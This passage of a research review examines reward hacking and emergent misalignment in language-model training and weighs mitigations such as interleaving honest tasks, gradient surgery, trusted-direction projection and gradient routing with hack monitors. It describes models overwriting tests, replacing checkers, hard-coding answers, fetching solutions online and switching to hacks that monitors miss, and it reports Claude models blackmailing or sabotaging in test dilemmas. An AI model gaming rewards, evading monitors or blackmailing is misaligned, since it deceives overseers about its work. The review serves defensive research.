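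They describe this as the same failure, but it was much rarer here. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from three models, so 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400. When the good examples were mixed in instead, the rate under the same prompt was above 20%. The amounts of data differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, but training on good examples at the end seems to have left far less of the behaviour than mixing them in.

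A correction made at the end of training may not last. In Ding and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a short return to mathematics training restored most of a skill that the intervening training had suppressed. If reward hacking returns as easily, a corrected model could relapse after a little more training in a hackable environment.

### What the standard test measures

*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines why studies disagree about whether interleaving good examples works, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. No single property of the good examples explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the test, whose questions are short. Lengthening the questions substantially shifted the measured misalignment in both models. The paper also identifies a region of the model's internal activations that predicts whether a set of good examples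 will protect the model. Rewriting good examples to fall in that region reduced misalignment in both models.

Cues usually make prompts longer, but the added length can explain at most a small part of the conditional misalignment in *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026). Mai and Kaczér trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice with 20% ordinary good examples added, then put a sentence about the user's situation before each test question. When the sentence came from the subject of the bad advice, 19%, 42% and 58% of answers were misaligned, respectively. With matching sentences about everyday matters, such as labelling spice jars, the rates were 1%, 2% and 12%.

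The standard test can also overstate misalignment. According to *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Qwen3-4B counts as misaligned under the usual method after fine-tuning on several benign datasets. A few per cent of misaligned answers therefore means little unless a control trained on benign data scores lower. Dubiński and colleagues' strongest results pass this check comfortably, since they found misaligned answers more than 20% of the time with the coding prompt and none in the original model.

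### Why training favours confinement

A model that hacks only where hacking works earns more than one that always hacks or never does. The same arithmetic applies to any feature that the model can use to sort tasks. Suppose $n_h$ hackable tasks and $n_o$ honest ones share a feature, such as a shell script that runs the tests, and the model can't tell them apart any further. As with a whole mixture, hacking every one of these tasks beats honest work if the hackable share, here $n_h / (n_h + n_o)$, is greater than the honest success rate $s$. Honest work therefore pays better only if

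$$n_o > n_h \, \frac{1-s}{s}$$

With $s = 0.3$, it takes at least 234 honest tasks with shell scripts to offset 100 hackable ones and make honesty the better policy. With $s = 0.05$, it takes more than 1,900. Honest tasks without shell scripts don't appear in the formula. A developer could add 10,000 mathematics problems, reducing the hackable share to about 1%, and hacking whenever there is a shell script would still earn as much reward as before. The mathematics could help only indirectly, for example by making the model better at the scripted tasks.

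Confinement is also stable once the model has learned it. If the model hacks only when the cue is present, its attempts at honest tasks without the cue contain no failed hacks to penalise, so training on more of those tasks does not remove the hacking.

Similar logic applies to supervised fine-tuning, although it has no reward. A model that gives bad answers in the bad data's context and good answers elsewhere fits a mixed dataset better than one that behaves the same way everywhere. Mai and Kaczér call this link between context and answer quality a spurious correlation. In the bad security data, every prompt mentions security and every answer is bad, while the added examples never mention security. The model can fit both by giving bad answers whenever a prompt mentions security, without learning to limit them to requests for security advice.

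An experiment that made the contexts easier to tell apart supports this explanation. *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* describes training models on bad chat data with strange system prompts. This reduced their general misalignment, but they still misbehaved on prompts like the training data, whether or not the strange system prompt was present, and on any other subject when it was.

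### Making contexts harder to tell apart

If the explanation is right, the honest tasks that help are those that look like the hackable ones. Mai and Kaczér tested a simple version of this idea with SFT. They used a short program to copy opening sentences from the bad data and put them before the questions in half of the added good examples, leaving the good answers unchanged. For example, a user's remark about being overwhelmed by security alerts on a laptop might now precede a question about a character from *Frozen*. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers when a test question began with a reminder of the bad data.

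| Added to the bad data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary good examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Good examples, half of them repeats | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half with sentences from everyday chat | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with sentences from the bad data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The last four rows all add the same number of good examples, equal to 20% of the bad data, so quantity can't explain why copying one sentence from the right context helped so much more. Sentences from everyday chat produced most of the benefit, so part of the problem was that the original good examples didn't describe a situation. On questions without a reminder, ordinary good examples had already reduced misalignment to between 2% and 6%, so a developer who tested only on those questions would have seen almost no reason to prefer the last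 row.

The method also worked when bad advice made up only a tenth of the customer's data. With ordinary good examples added, a reminder still produced misaligned answers 7.5% to 18.3% of the time. When half of those examples included sentences copied from the data, the rate was 2.0% to 4.1%. Mai and Kaczér tested one 7-billion-parameter model and used only such sentences as reminders, so the method may work less well against cues like a file format or a system prompt.

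They also repeated the poisonous-fish experiment. A sentence about cooking triggered more misalignment (25.3%) than a sentence about the sea (17.8%), although four-fifths of the recipes in training were safe. Evidently, a model can misbehave in a wider range of contexts than those in which its training examples were harmful. A hack learned in one flawed coding environment might likewise spread to sound ones that look similar.

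None of this removed the original bad behaviour. When the test question asked for security, legal or medical advice, the model gave bad advice in 93% to 99% of its coherent answers, with or without the copied sentences. The good examples contained the relevant context but no requests for such advice, so training on them did not correct the model's answers to those requests.

For reward hacking, the matching step would be to include the same task types in hackable and honest versions, with the same instructions, file names and tools. How well this works should depend on whether the model can see the loophole. If a flawed grader looks exactly like a sound one, the model can't know when a hack will pay, and the inequality above says how many honest versions it takes to make hacking a losing policy. If the loophole is visible, for instance because the test file is writable, the model can use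 the loophole itself as the cue. The honest versions may then teach it to check for one first. (This is an extrapolation, as none of these experiments trained a model on matched environments.)

The closest precedent is the SFT experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo that included unhackable versions of some question sets. Hacking still rose on held-out sets, perhaps because the model could tell from each question whether the hack would work.

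Matching the good examples to the subject of the bad data also has a drawback. Kaczér and colleagues point out that general good examples reduced broad misalignment more than the correct same-subject answers that OpenAI mixed into its bad data for GPT-4o. But those comparisons used standard questions with no reminders of the bad data. General examples may be the more efficient way to pass the standard test, while matched ones change behaviour in the context where the model learned to misbehave.

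### Does good behaviour spread any further?

Honest tasks would need less careful matching if good behaviour generalised more widely than bad. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after finding that the company's Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer or sabotage research in fictional dilemmas. They concluded that this happened mainly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, and the good behaviour it taught did not carry over to settings where the model acts through software tools.

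The first remedy was supervised fine-tuning of Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas. This reduced its misbehaviour rate on the test only from 22% to 15%, even though the training and test scenarios were similar in form. When the example answers also discussed the model's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of data reduced it to about 1%.

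A different kind of dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, did just as well with a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on it also did better in a broader automated audit than models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. The quality of the answers was decisive. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written constitution, the misbehaviour rate on the test was 19%.

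So good behaviour spreads poorly from examples alone, though it spreads better when the examples include an explanation. This is a problem for honest environments because most of them reward a correct result but don't include an explanation of why cheating is wrong. An honest coding task is more like Kutasov and colleagues' first dataset than their last.

Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company seven months later, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues tried several methods that failed to generalise before finding ones that worked.

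Training on documents about good behaviour has also had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and the benefits of such training survived later reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about misaligned AIs made a model's behaviour worse only in settings similar to those in the documents, and the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On realistic chat and agent tests, aligned and misaligned documents gave similar results. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier documents could still change what a model learns later. Two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

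Wider generalisation can also make behaviour worse. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* describes models that learned a behaviour from examples where it was appropriate and then carried it into contexts where it was harmful. An honest environment could have the same effect if it rewards behaviour that is appropriate only in that environment.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

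All the interleaving results so far come from SFT, apart from the GRPO run on school mathematics. Reinforcement learning might confine the behaviour less, because the model learns from its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting in GPT-4.1, SFT on the model's own answers left less conditional misalignment than SFT on another model's answers, but did not eliminate it. They did not test reinforcement learning.

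In a 2025 Anthropic study, models learned to hack through reinforcement learning and then received safety training, also by reinforcement learning, on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Misalignment disappeared from the chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. The safety training came after the models had learned to hack, so the study is evidence about correcting the behaviour later rather than about mixing honest tasks into the original training. It is still the clearest sign that confinement occurs outside supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

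Khursheed and colleagues added constitution questions, and Denison and colleagues added harmlessness training, to runs that rewarded hacking or gaming. Neither addition prevented the bad behaviour. In both cases, the good behaviour took a different form from the hacks, so the results fit the argument about context, but they also fit the simpler view that the honest training was too weak.

Kutasov and colleagues report the most encouraging result. They added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to the reinforcement learning environments that Anthropic uses to teach harmlessness, which were nearly all plain conversations. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools did not help answer them. The additions substantially reduced misbehaviour in the agentic dilemmas. Like copying sentences from the bad data, they made the good examples look more like the setting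 in which the model misbehaved. But the experiment did not reward misbehaviour, whereas a hackable environment would reward it throughout training. Until someone trains on matched hackable and honest environments together and measures hacking both with and without the cues, a low hack rate on unrelated tasks will be weak evidence that honest tasks have removed the habit.

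## Can task weights or gradient methods keep a hack from spreading?

A developer can keep the same mix of environments but change how strongly each one affects the model, or which parameters it updates. Giving a hackable environment less weight slows a hack but doesn't stop it, and the best-known method for resolving conflicts between tasks protects the hackable environment as much as the others. Sending the updates from detected hacks to a removable part of the network has worked much better, as long as a monitor catches enough of the hacks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning, but only some of it measures hacking.

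### Why weight isn't influence

Groups of attempts with identical scores drop out of a GRPO update, and they are more common in some environments than in others. Suppose a hackable and an honest environment each supply half of the groups. If 20% of the hackable groups and 80% of the honest ones have identical scores, the hackable environment supplies 80% of the groups that remain in the update.

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of skew in *Multi-Task GRPO* when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on an arithmetic game, logic puzzles and ARC, a set of pattern-recognition tasks. ARC produced far more groups with identical scores than the logic puzzles did, so it had much less influence than its weight implied. To correct for this, their sampler estimates the fraction $\rho$ of a task's groups that will have identical scores, then draws up to $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many prompts from that task.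 When $\rho = 0.8$, that is up to five times as many.

Gradients also differ in length. Wu and colleagues found a 15-fold gap in squared length across a mix of programming contests, Countdown, mathematics problems and questions about financial tables, and a 33-fold gap across tasks ranging from basic arithmetic to hard mathematics problems. A 33-fold gap in squared length is a 5.7-fold gap in length, so the model in effect learned arithmetic at 5.7 times the learning rate of the other tasks. The two distortions multiply, so if the hackable environment's gradients in the example above were also twice as long, it would have eight times the influence of an honest environment with the same weight.

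Larger gradients did not mean larger gains. Wu and colleagues measured the gain at a given step as the average reward over the next few dozen steps minus the average over the previous few dozen. In the first set, code had the largest gradients but some of the smallest gains. In the second set, arithmetic still had the largest gradients after it had almost stopped improving. They also sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, which should help if larger gradients mean there is more to learn, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.7 points in five of six comparisons.

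A developer can therefore judge an environment's influence only by measuring its gradients, not from its weight or from how fast its reward is rising. Noise inflates the squared length of a batch's gradient, so Wu and colleagues instead split each batch in two and took the inner product of the halves' gradients.

### What a newly found hack does to the update

A hackable environment's influence should also change sharply when the model finds the hack. Within a single task, Wu and colleagues found that gradients grow roughly in line with the average size of the advantages. If a fraction $p$ of the attempts in a group succeed, that average is

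$$2\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}$$

On problems the model can't solve, this quantity is zero until the first hack appears. It is 0.66 when one attempt in eight is a successful hack, peaks at 1 when half are, and returns to zero when all are. An environment full of very hard problems could thus go from almost no influence to a great deal and back while its weight stays the same.

This is an inference from the formula, because Wu and colleagues did not train on hackable tasks. Some evidence is consistent with it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that gradient length correlates with the accuracy of the reward, and they reduced hacking by steering training towards regions with small gradients. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, describes a sudden jump in the KL divergence from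 the starting model as often a sign of reward hacking, though it can also be a sign of instability. Neither source measures how much of a mixture's update comes from the environment with the hack.

Weights that adapt during training could make this better or worse. Ramesh and colleagues raise the weight of tasks with low scores or slow improvement, which increased accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. A hackable environment with very hard problems would get extra weight under this rule until the model found the hack, which gives the model more chances to find it. Its weight would then fall as its scores rose, because the rule treats a high score as success. (Ramesh and colleagues assume that the scores are right and did not test the method on hacks.)

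Their sampler could have mixed effects too. In honest environments, it would favour groups in which some attempts succeed and others fail, the only groups where a failed hack gets a negative advantage. In a hackable environment where nearly every attempt is a hack, it would favour the few groups that still contain an honest failure, and so keep reinforcing the hack after ordinary training had mostly stopped doing so.

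Lowering a hackable environment's weight slows the hack's growth there and may let environments that don't reward hacking outweigh it elsewhere, but any positive weight still rewards the hack. Only a weight of zero removes that reward, and the developer has to know which environment is hackable to set its weight to zero.

### Gradient surgery

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed changing the gradients themselves. They developed the method for image tasks and multi-task reinforcement learning, not for language models. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative. In that case, the algorithm removes from each gradient its component along the other:

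$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j \rangle}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j$$

With more than two tasks, it repeats this for each pair in random order and then adds up the results. It leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged.

Yu and colleagues expect conflict between two tasks' gradients to cause trouble when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the curvature is high. A step along the sum of the gradients then helps the dominant task less than the gradients predict and hurts the other task more. Conflict alone is not harmful in their view, since the sum is still the direction that improves the combined objective fastest.

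To see what this does to a hack, imagine a model with only two weights, one for programming skill and one for the tendency to exit early. The hackable environment's gradient is $(0, 4)$. In the honest environment, the model sometimes tries an early exit and fails, so the gradient there is $(1, -1)$. The inner product is $-4$, so the two conflict. Surgery changes the hackable gradient to

$$(0, 4) + 2\,(1, -1) = (2, 2)$$

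and the honest one to

$$(1, -1) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(0, 4) = (1, 0)$$

The table shows the combined update with and without surgery. The second row is for a model that never tries the exit in the honest environment.

| Honest gradient | Ordinary update | Update after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1)$ | $(1, 3)$ | $(3, 2)$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 4)$ | $(1, 4)$ |

In the first row, surgery protects the honest score, as Yu and colleagues designed it to do. The ordinary update would lower that score, because its inner product with $(1, -1)$ is $-2$, and the update after surgery would raise it, because the inner product is $+1$. But the tendency to exit early still rises, by 2 instead of 3, for two reasons. The altered hackable gradient can still promote the exit, as long as it adds enough programming skill to keep the honest score level. And because surgery treats the hackable environment like any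 other task, it also protects that environment's score by removing the part of the honest gradient that discourages the exit.

A developer who knew which environment was honest could alter only the hackable environment's gradient. The update would then be $(3, 1)$, which still makes early exits more common.

The second row is worse because the hack never lowers the honest score. That leaves no conflict for gradient surgery to remove, so the exit rises by the full 4. Training tends towards this situation when a model can tell the environments apart and hacks only in the flawed ones.

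### How much conflict is there to remove?

In language models, the gradients of whole tasks often overlap too little for gradient surgery to make much difference. Zhu and colleagues, for example, found near-zero overlap between subjects. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports gradient cosines mostly within about 0.15 of zero. Mathematics and code had slightly negative cosines with almost every other domain, and the most negative with each other. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) instead compared the weight changes from separate runs and found modest positive similarity.

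Gradient surgery can also miss harm that doesn't appear as gradient conflict. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), 9 of 16 repeated measurements during mixed training had a positive cosine, but some of those still involved substantial damage to a task. Ding and colleagues traced this kind of harm to particular parts of the network.

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* therefore applies the surgery to each module separately. The researchers used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on equal shares of mathematics and chat. The table shows average scores across all their benchmarks.

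| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixing | 40.4 | 25.9 |
| Surgery on the whole gradient | 44.2 | 30.1 |
| Surgery on each module | 44.9 | 30.2 |

Gradient surgery itself produced most of the gain, and applying it module by module added less than a point. The difference was larger when Llama also trained on instruction following, at 32.6 against 30.3. Adjusting each task's share of the training data did not eliminate negative transfer, since a Qwen model trained on 90% mathematics and 10% chat was still worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone. Surgery can therefore reduce negative transfer between honest tasks, but these scores measure ability, and none of these studies tested whether surgery reduces hacking.

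Zhu and colleagues suggest avoiding the conflict by training on each task separately and merging the weight changes afterwards. In their experiments, the merged model matched the single-task models. Although they don't discuss this use, the method could be useful against hacks, because a developer who later found a flaw in one environment could leave its changes out of the merge. But the merged model still has to perform well. In the modular surgery experiments, simply averaging separately trained models gave Qwen a score of 31.4, well below the 40.4 from ordinary mixing.

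### Allowing only trusted directions

Gradient surgery removes the part of a task's gradient that conflicts with another task. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking*, by Deng and colleagues, instead uses a projection method that keeps only the part of the gradient along a small set of directions learned from clean data. In the two-weight example, if clean training changed only the skill weight, the method would reduce the hackable task's gradient from $(0, 4)$ to zero.

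The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on clean examples for a few steps of supervised fine-tuning and extracted the main directions in which each weight matrix changed. They then ran reinforcement learning on a mathematics task with a loophole in the prompt, projecting each gradient onto those directions. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two |
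|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection onto 1 direction | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Projection onto 10 directions | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

With ordinary training, the hack took over within about 50 steps. With a single trusted direction, it had not taken over by step 400, and with five or ten, it had not taken over by step 200. Gradient regularisation, which Ackermann and colleagues recommend, only delayed the collapse.

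Neither projection nor regularisation needs labels for environments or attempts. Regularisation did better in experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, where it stopped models from hacking a language-model judge on mathematics tasks. The results for projection are preliminary by the paper's own account, and they come from one small model and one type of loophole, with no mixture of environments. Projection would also let through a hack that used the same directions as honest work.

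### How gradient routing works

Gradient routing lets the model learn the hack, but confines it to a part of the model's weights that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, studied it for pretraining, where even a little mislabeled harmful text might teach a dangerous capability. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* adapts it to reward hacking. The method needs a monitor, a program or model that reads each attempt and flags hacks. The monitor may miss many of them.

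1. The researchers freeze the original model and add two small adapters of equal size to every layer. They will keep one and remove the other.
2. The model attempts the tasks with both adapters switched on, and the environment scores the attempts as usual, hacks included.
3. Attempts that the monitor doesn't flag update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the removable one, at double strength.
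4. In separate "anchor" steps, the model trains with only the kept adapter switched on, ideally in an honest environment, so that this adapter learns to work alone.
5. After training, the researchers delete the removable adapter.

The doubling in step 3 keeps the total push towards a flagged hack the same as it would be without routing. Without the doubling, flagged hacks would grow more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a hidden penalty.

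The method also changes the advantages. Suppose that in a group of eight, four flagged hacks and one honest solution score 1, and three honest attempts score 0. Under ordinary GRPO, the honest solution gets +0.77 and each failure gets −1.29. The kept adapter learns only from the four honest attempts, so on balance it would learn to avoid what they have in common. The researchers instead subtract the average score of the unflagged attempts, which is 0.25. The honest solution then gets +1.55 and each failure gets −0.52, so the four advantages sum to zero.

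The model gains nothing by evading the monitor, since the monitor never affects the score. But a penalty for flagged hacks increases the relative reward for hacks that the monitor misses.

### Six toy environments

The researchers first compared the two approaches in six toy environments with the tiny model SmolLM2-135M. In one, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is. On colour questions only, it earns an extra 0.1 reward for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flags the last three but misses "indeed". Half of the prompts in each environment are unhackable and differ from the rest in a way the model can learn.

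When the researchers penalised flagged answers to the colour questions, the model learned to put "indeed" in every answer. Across the six environments, models trained by penalising or discarding flagged hacks still had high rates of the hacks that the monitor missed. Routing reduced both kinds of hacking more than any other method, while still improving the intended skill. In these experiments, routing still relied on some penalties, because its anchor steps penalised flagged hacks. Without anchor steps, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two environments.

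The researchers also had the monitor randomly skip 50%, 75% or 90% of the hacks it would normally catch. At every level, routing led to less hacking than penalties did, though often with worse performance on the intended task.

### When the monitor misses the main hack

Consistent gaps can be much more damaging. In the addition environment, the model earns the same extra reward for the four words when the sum is above 1,000. The monitor originally flagged any answer containing "indeed". When the researchers swapped which hacks the monitor could see, the model still hacked about 60% of the time after they removed the adapter.

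A likely reason is that the researchers had tuned each environment so that ordinary training would end mostly in hacks the monitor could detect. After the swap, training in the addition environment probably favoured a hack the monitor missed, and unflagged hacks also update the kept adapter. The same swap did little harm in two other environments, which the researchers attributed to the monitor still detecting a substantial fraction of the hacks.

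In the environment with the banana question, routing worked even though the monitor missed about four-fifths of the original model's hacks, so the share of hacks it can detect at the start can't be the whole explanation. It may matter more whether the monitor catches the hack that comes to dominate training. This would be hard for a developer to check, because a falling rate of flagged attempts could mean less hacking or a shift to hacks that the monitor misses.

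Routing can also fail if the hack crowds out honest attempts. In a sorting task, the researchers made hackable and unhackable prompts very hard to tell apart. The model tried the hack on all of them and never learned to sort. Routing doesn't change the scores, so it couldn't correct this. Penalties did slightly better because they made honest sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

### Countdown and two other benchmarks

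The largest reinforcement learning test used Qwen3-8B in the *Countdown-Code* environment, after the same SFT on partly hacked examples that the original researchers used. The monitor could detect only one hack, which replaces the checker with one that accepts anything. The researchers then tested the trained models on HumanEval and LeetCode problems in a similar two-file format. The table shows hack rates. For the two programming benchmarks, most rates are sums over the types of hack the researchers counted.

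| Model | Countdown | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| Ordinary training | Most attempts | 29% | 63% |
| Penalty for detected hacks | About 26% | 7% | 39% |
| Two adapters, no routing, one removed | About 22% | 3% | 24% |
| Routing, both adapters on | Up to 38% | 9% | 40% |
| Routing, one adapter removed | 1.6% | 1.2% | 9.9% |

With the penalty, the model stopped replacing the checker entirely. Instead, it deleted the check that each number appears exactly once, a change the monitor couldn't detect. A developer relying on that monitor would have thought the model was free of hacks.

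The last two columns are the best evidence so far that a gradient method can stop a hack from spreading. With both adapters on, the model often hard-coded the expected answers to LeetCode problems, a hack that isn't possible in Countdown. Removing the adapter brought hacking back down to about its original level on both benchmarks, so the adapter must have held something more general than the one hack the monitor flagged. The anchor steps used honest LeetCode problems, which may have helped on that benchmark, but the version without routing still hacked there 24% of the time.

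However, the spread was limited to begin with. When the researchers moved the prompts further from the training format, hacking stayed near its original level in four of five variants, even with both adapters on. In those four, removing the adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 points, so part of what it had learned was useful.

In another version, only half of the Countdown prompts were hackable, and the others stated that the test file was read-only. All methods then reached about the same accuracy on honest problems, because the model could keep practising the real task on the read-only prompts even if it hacked all the others. Routing's advantage over the alternatives shrank, and inoculation prompting did as well as routing.

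The team also tried routing in SFT, training Qwen3-32B on records of other models working at the command line. Half of these records contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of the hacked ones. When prompted to cheat at test time, the routed model did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without such a prompt, models trained with most methods hacked less than about 5% of the time, too rarely to tell the methods apart. Each result comes from a single training run.

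### Why unlabelled hacks may end up in the same place

The researchers suggest three reasons why removing the adapter also removes hacks that the monitor missed. First, in reinforcement learning, a model that already earns full reward with a detected hack gains little by finding another. This seems to have happened in Countdown, where the undetectable hacks never became common. Second, the removable adapter may make undetected hacks more likely while it is switched on, leaving less for the kept adapter to learn. Third, the removable adapter may already contain features that are useful for hacking in general. Updates from undetected hacks would then strengthen those features instead of building new ones in the kept adapter. The evidence for the last two reasons is weak.

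If the third reason is right, a developer might not need labels. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a small experiment by one researcher on Qwen3-4B, tested this on LeetCode problems where the model can overwrite the tests. The first method tried to detect hacks by comparing the model's internal activity with a "hacking direction" computed from about 20 pairs of clean and cheating solutions. In an early trial this worked perfectly, but so did a direction computed from text about vampires and werewolves. The hacks in that trial came from another source and were easy to tell apart from the model's own writing. The hacking direction was too imprecise on the model's own hacks.

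The researcher then dropped the detector and used the pairs only to set the adapters' starting weights, so that one adapter would be more likely to learn hacks. Removing that adapter cut the hack rate from 53% to 20%. Reversing the direction should have spoiled the effect, but the hack rate was still only 22%, so most of the reduction may have come from removing any adapter.

Labels could also come from gradients. Wang and colleagues used gradient fingerprints to separate hacking from honest attempts, and the same fingerprints could be used to choose which updates to route. However, their score of around 80% came from tests within single environments.

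### What each method has to know

| Method | Hackable environments | Hacked attempts | What else it needs | Tested on hacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weight for hackable tasks | Yes | No | Nothing | Not in these studies |
| Adaptive weights | No | No | Scores that reflect real success | No |
| Gradient surgery | No | No | A separate gradient for each task | No |
| Gradient regularisation | No | No | Nothing | Yes, with mixed results |
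| Trusted directions | No | No | Clean examples | Yes, in one 3B model |
| Gradient routing | No | Some of them | Anchor tasks, preferably honest | Yes, up to 8B in reinforcement learning |

Developers can use adaptive weights and gradient surgery without knowing which environments are hackable or which attempts are hacks, but none of these studies tested them on hacking. Both methods treat every score as accurate, so there is little reason to expect them to work against a hack that raises the score in one environment without lowering it in another. Trusted directions avoid this problem by relying on clean examples, which a developer can check once, before training.

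A developer who knows only which environments are hackable can't tell which attempts are hacks. The developer could route every update from a flawed coding environment to the removable adapter, but deleting the adapter would then also delete much of the programming skill the model learned there from attempts that weren't hacks.

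## Is it better to repair hackable environments or to change what the model learns from them?

A developer who knows that an environment is hackable can repair it, which removes the reward for the hack and keeps the useful practice. Reports from three AI developers in 2026 show that flaws are common and that models often respond to a repair by finding another hack. For the hacks that remain, developers can discard or penalise attempts that use them, or change the prompt so that the model learns less from those attempts. Most of these methods need a way to identify suspect attempts or environments. The evidence on repairs and penalties comes mainly from reinforcement learning and tests of finished models, and the evidence on prompts mainly from supervised fine-tuning.

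### Flaws in real mixtures

While training Avalon-M1 with reinforcement learning, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Every one to three days, they searched between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded sessions for warning signs, such as a model reading the grader's files or many sessions ending with exactly the same score. They also rebuilt the submissions from the three best sessions in each environment and checked what they actually did. The table shows the flaws that made hacks possible, and some repositories had more than one.

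| Flaw | Example | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback reveals the answer | Every failed attempt gets a list of the hidden tests | 60 |
| A constant answer scores well | An interpreter prints "error" for every program | 16 |
| The model can hand the work to an existing tool | A server "written in Rust" just starts one written in Python | 15 |
| The model can find the solution | The project's history includes the later fix | 14 |
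| The reward favours the wrong thing | The score rises with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| The model can store the answers | A compiler contains the outputs of the public test programs | 2 |

Many of the other fixes had nothing to do with hacking, so the 305 fixes are not a count of hackable environments. For example, 49 repositories had failures that ended sessions early, and 34 had broken or wrongly graded tasks.

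Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was making environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments in a production mixture and reinstated them only after repair. The flags covered broken and misconfigured tasks as well as reward hacking, so the share known to be hackable was probably lower. But some flawed environments escaped detection, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms.

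A flaw in some environments can affect a model's behavior in others before anyone repairs it. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the model also wrote the notes when the prompt didn't mention one. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company resumed training from a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments.

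### How hacks survive repairs

Zarov and colleagues found that when they closed one route to a hack, the model often used another. In one set of software tasks, the model could read the official fix in the project's history, so they deleted the history after the task's starting point. A later audit found that the model had instead downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The team couldn't cut off the network because some tasks need it to install software, so they wrote rules that block particular addresses.

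In another environment, the task was to write a new C compiler, but an existing one, gcc, was available on the same machine. A model could therefore run gcc on the public test programs and store the outputs. To catch this, the environment also tested each submission on copies of the programs with renamed variables and different spacing. One agent wrote a lookup table that ignored names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. Further changes to the programs, such as adding redundant parentheses, made the table fail 98.6% of the time, but Zarov and colleagues consider fresh test programs for each build the only complete fix.

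Constant answers have a more general remedy, which is to subtract what a guesser would earn. If the task is to tell valid inputs from invalid ones, one such score is Youden's $J$:

$$J = \text{share of valid inputs accepted} + \text{share of invalid inputs rejected} - 1$$

A program that rejects everything gets $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, and one that flips a coin gets $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$. A perfect program gets 1. One cryptography environment had instead multiplied the two shares, which gives 0 for rejecting everything but 0.25 for flipping a coin. The team estimated that a coin-flipping program would have scored eight times as much under that rule as a partly working one.

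*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi searched for hacks before training. Its engineers first removed build logs, later commits and other traces of the solution from coding tasks, and restricted network access. They then gave the environments to a "hack agent", a model that looks for exploits. It found many that the engineers had not seen, so they kept making repairs and rerunning it until it could no longer exploit any of the environments.

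The hack agent found nothing more, but it could have missed something, so Xiaomi continued to audit attempts during reinforcement learning and gave zero reward to any coding attempt that a grader model confirmed as a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. This low rate can't be credited to the repairs alone, because Xiaomi had already trained the model on examples of correcting its own hacks. The rate also excludes any hacks that the grader missed.

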